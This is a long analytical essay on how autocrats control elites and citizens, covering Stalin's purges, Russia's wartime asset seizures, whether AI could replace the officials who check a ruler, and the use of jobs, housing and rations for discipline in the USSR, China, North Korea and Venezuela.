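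Most senior officials had little reason to oppose the takeover. They owned no farms or factories, and a planned economy would give them more posts to fill and more people to command. The danger to them came later, in 1937 and 1938, when the secret police shot about 680,000 people, most of them ordinary citizens. According to Khrushchev's 1956 speech to the party, the police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934. Historians disagree about how much Stalin feared a plot and how much he feared treason in the coming war. After the purge, no group of officials could credibly threaten him, and he ruled until he died in 1953.

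Arresting so many managers and engineers disrupted industry, but Stalin could replace them because the technical institutes had trained a new generation. Alexei Kosygin, a future prime minister, became director of a Leningrad textile mill in 1937, and by early 1939, aged 34, he ran the whole Soviet textile industry.

Junior officials who profit from a purge may help to carry it out. Dagens' *New research shows that career anxiety drives — and topples — regimes* describes a 2026 book by Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel that uses the career records of 15,000 Argentine officers and includes Stalin's Soviet Union among its other cases. Officers whose careers had stalled tended either to join repressive units to prove their loyalty or to take part in coups. A ruler who blocks too many careers therefore gains officers willing to carry out repression, but also some who may join a coup.

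Purges may be riskier than Stalin's success suggests. Baturo and Olar compared dismissals with reshuffles, which move people between posts, in autocracies and communist Politburos. Dismissals weaken a ruler's colleagues, but they also create conflict and uncertainty that can shorten his time in power. Reshuffles make it harder for colleagues to organize and still leave them a reason to want the regime to survive.

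The men who succeeded Stalin shot his police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in December 1953, but after that they generally let defeated leaders live. When they removed Khrushchev in 1964, he retired on a pension. They made their own lives much safer without giving up central planning. Soviet officials wanted to prevent one man from controlling them, and a ruler who shared power could keep a planned economy without threatening them.

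### Russian seizures since 2022

Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian prosecutors have used the courts to take hundreds of private companies from their owners, alleging corruption, illegal privatization in the 1990s, foreign control or "extremism". According to Kommersant, the law firm NSP counted 980 billion rubles of seized assets in January to August 2026, down from about 2 trillion in the same months of 2025. Digi24's *Rusia a confiscat de la privați aproape o mie de miliarde* gives more of NSP's figures. The last row of the table below comes from the Moscow agency AK&M, as cited in UA.News' *In Russia, confiscations accounted for 40% of M&A value in 2026*.

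| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-corruption suits | 13 | 45 | 54 (to August) |
| Assets seized in those suits, billion rubles | 155 | almost 1,200 | about 745 (to August) |
| All seizures, billion rubles | not given | 3,100 | 980 (to August) |
| Seizures as a share of the value of all company takeovers | 7% | just over 20% | 40% |

The last two rows seem to conflict, probably because NSP and AK&M are counting different things. If the value of seizures had halved while their share of takeovers doubled, the total value of takeovers would have fallen by about three-quarters. Roman Makarov, an NSP partner, says the value of seizures fell because the state had already taken many of the largest companies. Prosecutors now more often pursue former officials, including some who are not especially rich.

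Totals since 2022 vary too. The head of Russia's state property agency says that more than 800 companies have passed to the state, and Digi24 puts the assets at over 7.6 trillion rubles. UNN's *In 2025, Russia nationalized private assets worth over 3 trillion rubles* gives a lower figure of 4.3 trillion to the end of 2025, from Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, an interested party. Сега's *Русия национализира над 800 компании* reports that Russian prosecutors claim 2.4 trillion for 2024 and over 4 trillion for 2025. Those two years exceed the Ukrainian total, but prosecutors also claim to have recovered forests and other public property.

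The largest case appears to be that of Vadim Moshkovich, a former senator who owned the farming company Rusagro. In June 2026 the Interior Ministry announced the confiscation of assets worth 550 billion rubles ($7.59 billion), according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026). Konstantin Strukov, a regional deputy for Putin's party, United Russia, also lost his company, one of the country's largest gold miners, despite his loyalty.

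Officially, the state sells such companies to the highest bidder, but Russian economists cited by UA.News estimate that more than 90 per cent of the assets go to state corporations or people close to Putin. Digi24 names Gazprom, Rosatom, Rostec and the bank VTB among the main beneficiaries, along with business groups linked to the Kovalchuk, Rotenberg and Patrushev families. Novaya Gazeta Europe, cited by Сега, traced at least 11 of the companies to organizations close to Arkady Rotenberg, a friend of Putin's. Ten others had directors connected with Dmitry Patrushev, whose father used to run the security service.

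This looks much like how the strong ruler behaves in Guriev and Sonin's model, taking from one oligarch with the support of another. Prosecutors go after one owner at a time, and the others can hope to be spared, or even to receive the company. Some of the richest Russians, frightened by the seizures, "voluntarily" gave hundreds of billions of rubles to the state budget, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua.

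Helping to carry out the seizures does not guarantee lasting security. In July 2026 the prosecutor general dismissed the senior official who had led them, according to The Moscow Times' *Prosecutor General Ousts Official Overseeing Wartime Corporate Asset Seizures* (2026).

The seizures also show how much Putin still needs allies. He has mostly moved companies from owners he didn't need to state managers and friends, who can still collect rents from the companies. The economist Andrei Yakovlev thinks the struggle over assets has intensified because the war is using up resources, leaving less to share. If that is right, Putin is taking property partly because he must keep paying his allies. A decree he signed in August 2026 goes further, letting the state take temporary control of refineries, telecommunications networks and other sites whose owners fail to protect them from Ukrainian drones.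 It could affect up to 167 private sites, though UA.News reported that the state had not yet used it.

### Could AI take the officials' place?

In the earlier numerical example, resistance from allies raised the ruler's yearly risk of losing power from 0.10 to 0.15, enough to make him keep the market even if planning worked perfectly. He would centralize if AI weakened the allies just enough that doing so raised the risk only to 0.13, even though they would still have some power to threaten him.

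AI might weaken officials' ability to block centralization by taking over their work. Stalin could shoot his managers because he had young engineers to promote, and a ruler with software that inspects factories, allocates materials and reports shortfalls would need fewer replacements. Officials who threatened to resign or hide information would then have less bargaining power. But a ruler who had automated the planning ministry would still depend on soldiers unless machines replaced them too.

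A ruler could also use AI to create new allies. Kaire sees signs of this in China, where one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the new Central Science and Technology Commission. The state promotes AI companies that follow Xi's priorities and disciplines entrepreneurs who are more independent. People who owe their careers to Xi could become a second base of support and give him more freedom in dealing with the established party elite. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this goes. Such allies also depend on the ruler mainly while they are new, and may become harder to dismiss once the government relies on their systems.

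A ruler could hardly check for himself whether the planning system was following his orders, so he would have to rely on whoever ran it to tell him. That person would be like a vizier, a chief minister who may decide to replace his master. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes work in progress on a model in which a ruler's right-hand man can try to take his place in a coup. The model builds on work by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, who argued that dictators often prefer mediocre deputies because clever ones are better at judging when a plot would succeed.

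A ruler who put a mediocre official in charge of the planning system might bring back some of the inefficiency that AI was supposed to remove. He could instead divide control among several agencies so that none could misuse the system alone. But if each agency could stop the system, he would have a new group of allies to reward.

The old allies may rebel before the planning system is finished. Suppose the ally who receives 10 a year and would get 2 after a takeover looks ten years ahead, and the system takes three years to install. If he rebels at once, he has a 60 per cent chance of keeping his 10 a year and otherwise gets nothing, so he can expect 60 over the ten years. If he waits and the system works, he gets 30 during installation and 14 afterwards, a total of 44, so he rebels now if he is sure it will work. But if he thinks it has only an even chance of working, and expects to keep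 his 10 a year if it fails, waiting is worth 72. With these numbers, he rebels only if he thinks the chance that it will work is above about 71 per cent.

Even an ally who sees the danger of centralization needs others to help him resist it. In June 2023 Russia's defence ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. The order would have ended Yevgeny Prigozhin's control of Wagner, a private army that, according to Putin, had received more than 86 billion rubles from the state in a year. A week before the deadline, Prigozhin's men occupied the army's headquarters in Rostov and set off for Moscow. No senior commander openly joined them, and he called off the mutiny within a day. Two months later he died in a plane crash. Officials facing a planning system would find it even harder to agree on when to act, because they would have no fixed deadline and might not all believe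 the system would work.

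## Do private wealth and independent livelihoods protect opposition?

Prigozhin paid his soldiers largely with state money, which Putin could stop. Opponents without an army also need money for food, offices and leaflets, and they are safer if the ruler does not control its source. Liberal economists have long concluded that private property protects political freedom, even for people who own very little.

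### The millionaire and the petty official

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) argues that nobody can control only the economic part of life. Almost everything people do requires goods that others produce, so an authority that controls production also decides which aims people can pursue. He begins one chapter with Trotsky's warning that where the state is the only employer, "who does not obey shall not eat".

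In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek argues that nationalization creates a power nobody had before. Socialists could reply that it only transfers to the public a power that rich owners already had. But Hayek points out that when many people own property, a worker whom one owner refuses to hire can try another. He concludes that a millionaire has less power over his employees than the lowest official who decides whether they may work at all. He adds that a person who owns nothing and belongs to a small minority is freer if other members of the minority own businesses and can employ him than if all property is communal and he has a nominal share in it.

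Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that private enterprise separates economic power from political power and lets each offset the other, an argument reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Friedman on Capitalism and Freedom*. He thought private enterprise was necessary for political freedom but not sufficient. He applied the argument to political campaigns. In a capitalist country, he wrote, a radical needs to persuade only a few rich people to pay for his cause, as Friedrich Engels paid for Karl Marx's. In a socialist country, someone campaigning for capitalism would have to earn his living from the state, then persuade a state mill to sell him paper and a state printer to print on it.

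A dictatorship with a market economy therefore does not refute Friedman. *Ideology and Utopia in Milton Friedman*, a critique in the magazine Dissent, argues that his thesis is too imprecise for evidence to prove or disprove it. That criticism is fair for the thesis as a whole, but evidence can show whether rich patrons and private jobs have helped opponents of particular rulers.

The sociologist Barrington Moore drew a related conclusion from history in *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966): "No bourgeois, no democracy." English merchants and commercial landowners were strong enough to limit the crown's power. In Germany and Japan, weaker industrialists allied themselves with the landed aristocracy and the state, and both countries became fascist. In Moore's account, democracy therefore required a middle class that was independent as well as rich.

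Private property might help the opposition through large fortunes or ordinary incomes. Suppose a party needs 10 million a year. One rich owner could give all of it, or 100,000 supporters could give 100 each. The ruler can stop the owner with a single arrest, but stopping the supporters is harder unless he can threaten all their jobs at once.

### What happened to Khodorkovsky's money

Mikhail Khodorkovsky acquired the oil company Yukos in 1995 for a little over $300 million, in auctions his own bank helped run. By 2003 he was the richest man in Russia, and Yukos pumped about a fifth of the country's oil. He gave money to two liberal parties, Yabloko and the Union of Right Forces, while other Yukos shareholders supported the Communists. His foundation, Open Russia, paid for education and civic projects, and he bought the newspaper Moscow News. Yukos also lobbied members of parliament against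 higher oil taxes. At a televised Kremlin meeting in February 2003, he complained to Putin about corruption and brought up a suspicious purchase by the state oil company Rosneft.

Police arrested his business partner Platon Lebedev that July. In October, six weeks before a parliamentary election, armed agents boarded Khodorkovsky's plane in Siberia and arrested him too. Neither liberal party won the 5 per cent of the vote it needed to enter parliament as a party. The tax authorities then demanded more than $20 billion from Yukos. In December 2004 the state auctioned the company's main oil producer to an unknown firm, which Rosneft bought within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

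His support for the opposition may not have been the only reason. Yukos had used tax schemes that other companies used too, he was discussing the sale of a large stake to an American oil company, and Rosneft wanted the oil. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2011 that Russia had treated Yukos unfairly, but did not find proof of a political motive. In 2014, arbitrators in The Hague concluded that Russia had set out to bankrupt the company and take its assets.

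Other owners could take his fall as a warning, whatever its exact cause. Roman Abramovich had stayed on good terms with the Kremlin, and in 2005 he and his partners sold the oil company Sibneft to state-controlled Gazprom for $13 billion. Oleg Deripaska told the Financial Times in 2007 that he would give up his aluminium company if the state asked for it. Few large owners openly funded Putin's opponents after that. Alexei Navalny, the best-known opposition leader of the next decade, raised much of his money in small donations over the internet. In 2021 a Russian court declared his organization extremist, and prosecutors have since charged people who gave it small sums.

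Khodorkovsky's fortune was easy to attack. He owed it to a privatization that many Russians considered theft, and he could not move the oil wells abroad. A fortune did help the opposition in Ukraine in 2004. Petro Poroshenko, who had made his money in confectionery, owned Channel 5, a television station that reported on fraud in that year's presidential election while the larger channels mostly followed the government's line. A court froze its accounts, but the station stayed on the air, and the opposition candidate won when the vote was repeated. President Leonid Kuchma was less able than Putin to frighten all of his country's richest men, because they belonged to rival groups and he was about to leave office.

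### A school director in the provinces

McMann's *Economic Autonomy and Democracy* describes a man who founded a branch of a political party in a post-Soviet province. Between 1991 and 1997, the provincial authorities fired him three times from his job as a school director. Other members had similar trouble at work, and the branch shrank from 100 people to 12. He could not find a job beyond the officials' reach, and his wife asked him to stay out of politics so he could feed the family. He and the other leaders dissolved the branch, although the party was thriving elsewhere in the country.

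McMann calls the ability to earn a living independently of the state "economic autonomy". To see whether it mattered more widely, she compared two Russian provinces on the Volga, Samara and Ul'ianovsk, and two provinces of Kyrgyzstan, Osh and Naryn, using 252 interviews, printed sources and observation. She rated each province on eight guarantees that the political scientist Robert Dahl considered essential to democracy, such as the freedom to form organizations and access to alternative sources of information. Samara scored as more democratic than Ul'ianovsk, and Osh as more democratic than Naryn. In both countries, people in the more democratic province could more easily make a living without the state. National laws and institutions cannot explain these differences, because both provinces in each pair had the same ones.

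An invented example shows how McMann's argument works. A teacher who earns 100 a month has a 20 per cent chance of losing her job if she joins an opposition party. If she could find another job in two months, her expected loss of pay is 40. In a province with few other jobs, where finding one would take her twenty months, the expected loss is 400. McMann adds that officials have more reason to punish people where punishment works. If they fire activists twice as often in that province, the expected loss there rises to 800.

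The comparison leaves some doubt about the cause. Ul'ianovsk's governor in the 1990s, Yuri Goryachev, controlled food prices and was slow to privatize. A governor like that might have harassed his opponents even if they had all worked in private jobs. The interviews are better evidence than the rankings, because activists said in them that they had given up politics to keep their jobs.

Private employment did not guarantee independence either. McMann reports that officials also punished activists by ending leases and disconnecting utilities. For example, a city that owns a private bakery's building can close the bakery by ending its lease.

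Puchalska (2007), in *Economic Autonomy and Democracy*, a review of McMann's book, raises a bigger objection. Millions of people who brought down the communist governments of Eastern Europe worked for the state. In August 1980 managers at the Gdańsk shipyard in Poland dismissed Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator and activist, five months before she was due to retire. Her colleagues went on strike to get her back. Solidarity, the union that grew out of that summer's strikes, soon had nearly ten million members, most of them state employees.

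McMann partly anticipates this. She allows that people may join a single street protest with others of their class, but thinks they consider their own economic risks before committing to politics for years. A strike also changes those risks, because managers can replace one crane operator much more easily than a whole shipyard. When the Polish government banned Solidarity and jailed its leaders, the Catholic Church and Western trade unions helped support dismissed activists, so they had some income the state did not control. McMann's claim that people without economic autonomy will not take part in opposition politics is too strong, but Solidarity is consistent with the weaker claim that such people need more help to take part.

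State employees can matter a great deal if they do join protests. A study of major anti-regime protest movements since 1900, described by the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, found that the chance of democracy depended on who was protesting. In Tunisia in 2011, organized labour was part of a broad coalition, and the main union federation had many public-sector members. Urban professionals made up a larger share of Egypt's movement, and democracy there did not last.

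### Who came to the Moscow demonstrations

In December 2011 Russians began protesting against fraud in a parliamentary election. The political scientist Bryn Rosenfeld wanted to know whether middle-class people who worked for the state were less likely to join in than those who worked for private companies. An ordinary opinion poll would include too few protesters to compare the two groups. If 2 per cent of a city's residents protest, a poll of 1,000 people will include about 20 protesters.

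Rosenfeld's *Reevaluating the Middle Class Protest Paradigm* uses a case-control design, which epidemiologists developed to study rare diseases. They compare people who have a disease with people who don't, checking, for example, how many in each group smoked. Rosenfeld's cases were protesters whom the Levada Center, an independent polling organization, interviewed at four Moscow demonstrations between late 2011 and early 2013. Police had fenced off the demonstrations and set up entry points, which made it easier to interview a representative sample.

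Suppose a survey at a demonstration finds 200 professionals who work for the state and 400 who work for private companies, while a survey of the whole city finds 300 of each. State professionals are then half as likely to protest, since

(200/400) ÷ (300/300) = 0.5.

These numbers are invented, but Rosenfeld's real result was in the same direction. Professionals employed by the state were significantly less likely to protest than private-sector professionals, even those with similar political views. She estimates that another 90,000 people would have protested if state professionals had turned out at the same rate as private ones.

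She adjusted for political views, so the difference is less likely to be explained by the state employing more of Putin's supporters. But cautious people may prefer state jobs and avoid demonstrations wherever they work. The estimate of 90,000 assumes that the jobs account for the whole difference, so it may be too high.

Rosenfeld extended the argument beyond Russia in her book *The Autocratic Middle Class*. Using surveys from across the post-communist world, she found that middle-class people who worked for the state supported democracy less than those with private jobs. A University of Oxford lecture (2026) outlines one explanation, in which graduates who expect the best jobs and wages to come from the state stop pressing for change. The school director, by contrast, wanted to stay active but could not afford to. A ruler has to keep paying people who are loyal for the benefits, whereas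 fear may keep others quiet even when their wages fall.

Counting everyone with a private employer as independent may also understate the effect of relying on the state. The Russia Program's *From Wages to Loyalty* puts projected military spending in 2024–25 at nearly 40 per cent of Russia's federal budget and about 7 to 8 per cent of GDP. It finds that growth has spread from arms factories to a wide range of related businesses. A survey would count workers at a private firm that makes army boots as privately employed, though their wages depend on the defence ministry.

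### Owners who prefer the ruler

Private owners often have good reasons to support a dictator. In a 2000 article, *Contingent Democrats*, the political scientist Eva Bellin argued that business owners in late-developing countries support democracy only when it suits them, which depends on how much they fear the poor and how much they rely on the state for cheap credit, protection from imports and control of workers. Tunisian industrialists had built their businesses with the help of state subsidies and tariffs, and did little to challenge the government. Brazilian industrialists turned against military rule in the late 1970s, after they began to doubt that the generals served their interests.

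Bellin applied the same reasoning to workers. Members of an official union who have secure jobs and earn more than other workers may not want to give power to a poorer majority. This reasoning makes it harder to predict whom Tunisia's or Egypt's unions will support, but it fits Rosenfeld's evidence on state professionals.

China has many more private businesses than Tunisia, but most of their owners have not demanded democracy. Bruce Dickson surveyed Chinese entrepreneurs and local officials in 1999 and 2005, and found that the two groups had similar political views. The share of entrepreneurs in the Communist Party rose from about 13 per cent in 1993 to more than a third by the mid-2000s. Many of these "red capitalists" had joined the party before they went into business, and their connections helped them get loans and licences. Some entrepreneurs might have hidden critical opinions from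 a survey because they feared for their businesses. But entrepreneurs did not organize against the party either, even before its campaign against technology companies gave them more reason to be afraid.

Moore's rule therefore needs his qualification about independence. A rich owner with a state contract may be less free to oppose the ruler than a dentist with a few hundred private patients. The growth of a business class dependent on the state might also help explain how the dictatorships in Kaire's study could open their economies without becoming less repressive.

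### When private employers punish dissent

Charles Lindblom accepted in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that liberal democracy had arisen only in countries with market economies. But he also thought business had a "privileged position" in American politics, because companies have more money and status than other groups and because governments need the taxes they pay. Companies can use this position against people whose politics they dislike. In Russia, where owners have their own reasons to fear the government, Vladimir Ashurkov lost a senior post at the private conglomerate Alfa Group in 2012 after he began working with Navalny. Puchalska takes another example from McMann's own book, in which businesspeople in Tol'iatti, a city in the relatively democratic province of Samara, bought shares in two newspapers. When the staff refused to work for them, the businesspeople had one editor beaten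 and another killed.

Friedman discussed a milder case, the Hollywood blacklist. From the late 1940s, film studios agreed not to hire suspected communists. He condemned the agreement, but observed that producers kept buying scripts that blacklisted writers sold under false names, because they wanted good scripts. One of these writers, Dalton Trumbo, won an Academy Award in 1957 as "Robert Rich". Competition between employers partly protected Trumbo, as Friedman thought it would. It did much less for blacklisted actors, who could not appear on screen under a false name.

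Private owners who act together can be as hard to escape as a state. In 1960 white landowners in Fayette County, Tennessee, evicted Black tenant farmers who had registered to vote, and local merchants refused to sell them supplies. Some of the families spent the winter in tents on a farm owned by Shepard Towles, who was Black. The federal government sued, and in 1962 the landowners agreed to stop punishing people for voting. Both the evictions and the refuge depended on private property. The families could hold out because neither Towles nor the federal government answered to the white landowners.

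In most of these cases, independence from whoever wanted to punish the opposition mattered more than private ownership. Hayek thought a badly paid unskilled worker in Britain had more freedom to shape his life than many small entrepreneurs in Germany, who still legally owned their businesses. A ruler can use licences, loans and contracts to take away owners' independence. Full state ownership could still leave opponents worse off, since a government that owned every farm in Fayette County could have refused the families a place for their tents.

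## How does control of housing, food and jobs discipline people?

A government that supplies people's homes or food can punish them without a trial, by taking those things away. This works only if the state supplies something people need, people have no good alternative, and officials know who has dissented and can cut off those people without cutting off everyone else.

A formula shows why each condition matters. Let *L* be the value of what the state supplies to someone, and *A* the value of what that person could get elsewhere. Let *d* be the chance that a dissenter loses the supply, and *o* the chance that an obedient person loses it anyway. On average, obedience then saves a person

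(*d* − *o*)(*L* − *A*).

Suppose a state flat and rations are worth 100 a month and the best substitute is worth 20, so losing them costs a person 80. If dissenters have a 40 per cent chance of losing them and obedient people a 5 per cent chance, obedience is worth 35 per cent of 80, or 28. If a market raises the value of the substitute to 90, obedience is worth only 3.5. If officials don't know who dissented, or can only cut off a whole district, dissenters and obedient people face the same risk, and obedience is worth nothing, however badly people need the flat. This calculation leaves out anger, which can turn obedient people into dissenters when they see a neighbour evicted.

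### Soviet factories and residence permits

In November 1932, during the famine, the Soviet government ordered factories to dismiss any worker who missed a single day without good reason. Under the decree, translated in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History as *Dismissal of Workers for Absenteeism* (1932), the worker also lost the ration card and any factory lodging. The old limit had been three days a month, which the government said encouraged absenteeism because there was no unemployment. Workers who could easily find another job had little reason to fear dismissal.

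The shortage of labour weakened the new rule too. As Siegelbaum points out in *Labor Discipline*, recorded absenteeism fell after 1932, but perhaps only because managers who needed workers ignored absences. A decree of December 1938, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Labor Discipline Strengthened* (1938), threatened lenient managers with prosecution and gave dismissed workers ten days to leave factory housing. In June 1940 the government made quitting and absenteeism crimes. War was likely by then, but the government might have needed the courts less if evictions had worked.

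Employers also punished political dissent. In 1968 the underground bulletin Chronicle of Current Events listed people who had lost their jobs or party membership, many for signing letters about the trial of the dissidents Yuri Galanskov and Alexander Ginzburg. The letters had identified them to the authorities. The mathematician Igor Shafarevich later lost his post at Moscow University, as did his former student Andrei Tyurin. Shafarevich told the Chronicle in 1976 that neither of them had lost his whole income, because the university was not their main employer. He worried about losing contact with students.

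Most people had only one employer, and they could be jailed for being out of work. JTA's *Soviet Activist Arrested* describes Valery Sorin, a young Jewish engineer whom the authorities had twice refused permission to emigrate. He lost his job as a writer's secretary one September, and by the start of November he was in jail for "parasitism", the offence of not having a job.

The state also controlled who could live in the better-supplied cities. From 1932 people needed a residence permit, the *propiska*, to settle in Moscow and most other large cities. Human Rights Watch's *Russian Residence and Travel Restrictions* (1992) explains that officials followed secret instructions and could refuse a permit without giving a reason, and that applicants could not appeal. People who lived in a city without a permit could not get hospital care or schooling there. The Wilson Quarterly (1985) noted that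 applicants needed housing to get a permit but could not get housing without one.

Many people found a way round the rules. Buckley (1995), in *The Myth of Managed Migration*, writes that some migrants got permits by semi-legal means. A Russian sociologist told her that a professor who wanted a permit for a village nanny needed only to have a police officer's child in her class, presumably because she could pass the child in return. The Migration Policy Institute concludes that the permits did not significantly inhibit migration. The permits could still make people who had moved more obedient, because a Muscovite without a permanent permit could lose the right to stay.

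From the 1960s to 1987, Moscow enterprises brought in tens of thousands of workers a year on those terms. The newcomers lived in factory dormitories, where staff and fellow residents watched for drinking and absence, and they could earn permanent residence after at least three years of good conduct. The state controlled the housing and knew who had misbehaved, but employers were reluctant to expel anyone. In January 1983 a senior police officer complained to the city's leaders that managers kept persuading the authorities to let offenders stay. Some workers also did not think a Moscow permit was worth the wait. One construction enterprise hired 13,000 workers in 1977, and 40 per cent of them had quit or been fired by the end of the year.

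### The Chinese work unit

In Mao's China, an urban worker's employer was usually also the landlord. Country Studies' *Common Patterns* describes the work unit, or *danwei*, as an all-embracing organization to which the state assigned people for life, and Won's *What Comes Next After Socialism in China* calls it a small welfare state. Large state units ran clinics, canteens and nurseries, paid pensions and handed out coupons for scarce goods. They also kept a file on each employee, and workers needed the unit's permission to marry or change jobs.

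The sociologist Andrew Walder called the result "organized dependence" in *Communist Neo-Traditionalism* (1986). He distinguished workers' social and economic dependence on the enterprise, their political dependence on its management and their personal dependence on their superiors. A worker who wanted a larger flat, for example, needed an enterprise that had flats, a clean political record and a foreman who liked her. On this account the enterprise seldom had to evict anyone, because managers could favour a minority of loyal activists and everyone else had reason to stay on good terms with the superiors who reported on them.

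Walder relied on official sources and on interviews in Hong Kong with people who had worked in mainland factories. Emigrants may not be typical of those who stayed, and critics objected that he generalized across very different factories and gave too little weight to workers' protests. Most Chinese people also lived in villages, outside this system. Even in cities, some units could provide much more than others, so their workers had more to lose. In a survey of the industrial city of Tianjin, Walder (1992) found some support for the idea that a unit's housing and benefits depended on how much revenue its supervising government took from it.

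During the protests of spring 1989, many people in Beijing marched under the banners of their work units. Managers could see who was marching, but they could hardly evict a whole workforce, and some managers sympathized with the protesters.

The party's hold on workers also weakened for economic reasons. Walder (1994) puts more weight on markets, which gave workers and officials incomes that did not come from the party, than on stagnation, which had lasted too long to explain the timing. In China private employers multiplied, and in the late 1990s the state sold most urban flats to their tenants and laid off tens of millions of workers. Laid-off workers who owned their flats were poorer and less secure, but their former foremen had little power over them.

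### Rations that stopped coming

Until the 1990s, North Korea's food rationing met all four conditions. The state fed most people outside the collective farms, set each person's grain ration in grams by age and occupation, and issued coupons through workplaces. Buying grain privately was illegal. Noland (2024) writes that the country stood out among planned economies only for how rigorously it suppressed markets.

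Then the state ran out of food. According to Natsios's *The Politics of Famine in North Korea*, the government appears to have shut down the ration system in the north-east from 1994 and, in 1996, to have begun delivering food selectively to the capital, workers in critical industries and party officials. Natsios put famine deaths at 2 to 3 million. *Famine in North Korea* (Haggard and Noland, 2007) estimates 600,000 to 1 million, or 3 to 5 per cent of the population.

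The ration cuts depended on where people lived and what work they did, and hardly at all on whether they obeyed. A loyal clerk in the north-east lost her ration along with her disloyal neighbours, so obedience no longer protected her, while illegal trading might keep her alive. People in Pyongyang still received food, so they still had a reason to obey.

Once North Koreans had learned to trade, the government could not easily make them depend on rations again. Some workers paid their factory to mark them present while they ran a market stall. In 2005, after better harvests and generous foreign aid, the government banned private grain sales, seized grain in the countryside and tried to revive rationing, but the ban did not last. Daily NK recounts that the government tightened ideological control at the same time as it imposed the ban. *Is There a Famine in North Korea* (2025), a report by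 the human rights group HRNK, interprets the newer state grain shops as another way to keep the population loyal.

The North Korean government has used prisons to control people where it could no longer use hunger. In *Repression and Punishment in North Korea*, Haggard and Noland (2009) conclude from refugees' accounts that the penal system was central to how the state dealt with economic and social change. Noland also describes officials using harsh laws to extract bribes from people in private business. Police can threaten a trader with a labour camp, then take her money and let her go. An officer who lives on such bribes would lose income if the markets closed.

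### The Venezuelans who signed

In Venezuela, petitions against Chávez gave the government a list of its opponents. Between late 2002 and the end of 2003, more than 4.7 million people signed at least one of three petitions for a vote on removing him. Luis Tascón, a pro-government legislator, posted the signers' names on his website, saying people could then check whether anyone had forged their signature. A billboard in Caracas warned, "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not."

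Despite the threat, nearly 3.5 million people signed the third petition over four days. The electoral council questioned 1.2 million of the signatures and made those signers appear again in person. Just over half came back. Some of the rest may have been afraid, though others may never have signed. Chávez won the recall vote in August 2004 with 59 per cent.

By then someone had put the third list into a computer program called Maisanta, along with the electoral roll of 12.4 million voters and welfare records. The program spread widely through government offices after the vote. A user typed in an identity card number and saw the person's name, address and date of birth, whether they had signed, and whether they took part in several social programmes.

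Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, used the same program to measure what happened to the signers. The national household survey does not name people, but it records their sex, date of birth and parish. Few people in a parish share both a sex and a date of birth, so they could usually work out whether a respondent had signed. They matched 145,937 people surveyed between 1997 and 2006.

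Before the recall vote, signers' earnings and employment moved in line with those of non-signers. Compared with non-signers, signers' earnings were about 5 per cent lower in 2005 and 2006 than before the vote, and their employment rate was 1.5 percentage points lower. In the version Hsieh and colleagues published in 2011, the fall in employment is 1.3 points. Signers became about a tenth less likely to work for the state and more likely to work informally, without a contract or benefits.

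The economists found no comparable drop in income among people who had not signed but who had similar schooling or worked in the same occupations and industries. This makes it less likely that signers lost income because their kind of work was doing badly. Comparing the petitions gives better evidence. People who signed the third one lost about 9 per cent of their earnings, while those who signed only the first or second had no measurable loss. Tascón had published all three lists, but the program contained only the third, which suggests that officials punished the people they could look up easily.

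The timing evidence for the third petition alone is slightly weaker, because its signers were already earning about 3 per cent less in 2003 and 2004 and had begun shifting to informal work. Some employers may have used the website before the program existed, or something else may explain part of the loss. The economists' 2008 survey adds only a little evidence. Of 1,248 people, about 160 had changed jobs since 2002, and about 17 of those said politics had played a part.

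An average loss of 5 per cent could be consistent with severe punishments for some signers. For example, one signer in ten might have had to take a job at half the pay while the other nine lost nothing. Signers did not all lose their livelihoods, because Venezuela still had private employers who did not care who had signed.

Retaliation also reduced the country's output. If workers and employers share the gains from a good match equally, the total loss is twice what the workers lose. Signers were about a third of adults in the survey, so the economists estimate a loss of 2 × 5% × 33.7%, or about 3.4% of GDP. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it depends heavily on the assumed equal split. Still, a ruler lowers output when he gives jobs to loyal people instead of those who would do them better, and better planning would not remove that loss.

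### Food boxes and the fatherland card

A decade later, Venezuelans depended on the state for much more. Price controls and the collapse of imports had emptied the shops, and in 2016 Nicolás Maduro's government began selling boxes of rice, pasta, flour and oil at a tiny fraction of their market price. Local committees, run largely by supporters of the ruling party, decided who could buy them. In 2017 the government introduced an identity card, the *carnet de la patria* or "fatherland card", and paid many cash bonuses through it. The Chinese company ZTE helped build the card's database.

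During the May 2018 presidential election, government supporters set up "red points" near polling stations where voters could have their cards scanned, and Maduro had talked of a prize for those who voted. A scan recorded that someone had turned up, but the ballot was still secret, so the card could not identify those who voted against Maduro. It could still get supporters to vote or frighten people who weren't sure what the state knew. The UN human rights office reported in 2019 that members of the local committees monitored recipients' political activity. This was a slower and less certain way to identify opponents than reading a list of signatures.

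By the next presidential election, in July 2024, the boxes gave the government somewhat less power over people. The government had stopped enforcing most price controls in 2019 and let people pay in dollars, so anyone with dollars could buy food in the shops. Millions had emigrated, and many sent money home. Tally sheets that the opposition collected from more than 80 per cent of the voting machines showed its candidate winning about two-thirds of the vote. Maduro claimed victory anyway and relied on the police and the army to stay in office.

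The food programme also made some people rich. In 2019 the US Treasury accused the businessman Alex Saab of running a network that profited from overpriced food imports for the boxes. Theft like this may keep a ruler's allies loyal, but it leaves less food for the people he is trying to keep obedient.

### Welfare visits in China

After the mass layoffs of the 1990s, China's main payment to the urban poor was a minimum income guarantee called *dibao*. The political scientist Jennifer Pan argues in *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020) that a preoccupation with preventing unrest turned *dibao* into a tool of surveillance. The USC U.S.-China Institute's *Jennifer Pan on China's Welfare Program for the Urban Poor* explains that she calls this process "seepage" because one policy changes how officials allocate another policy's money.

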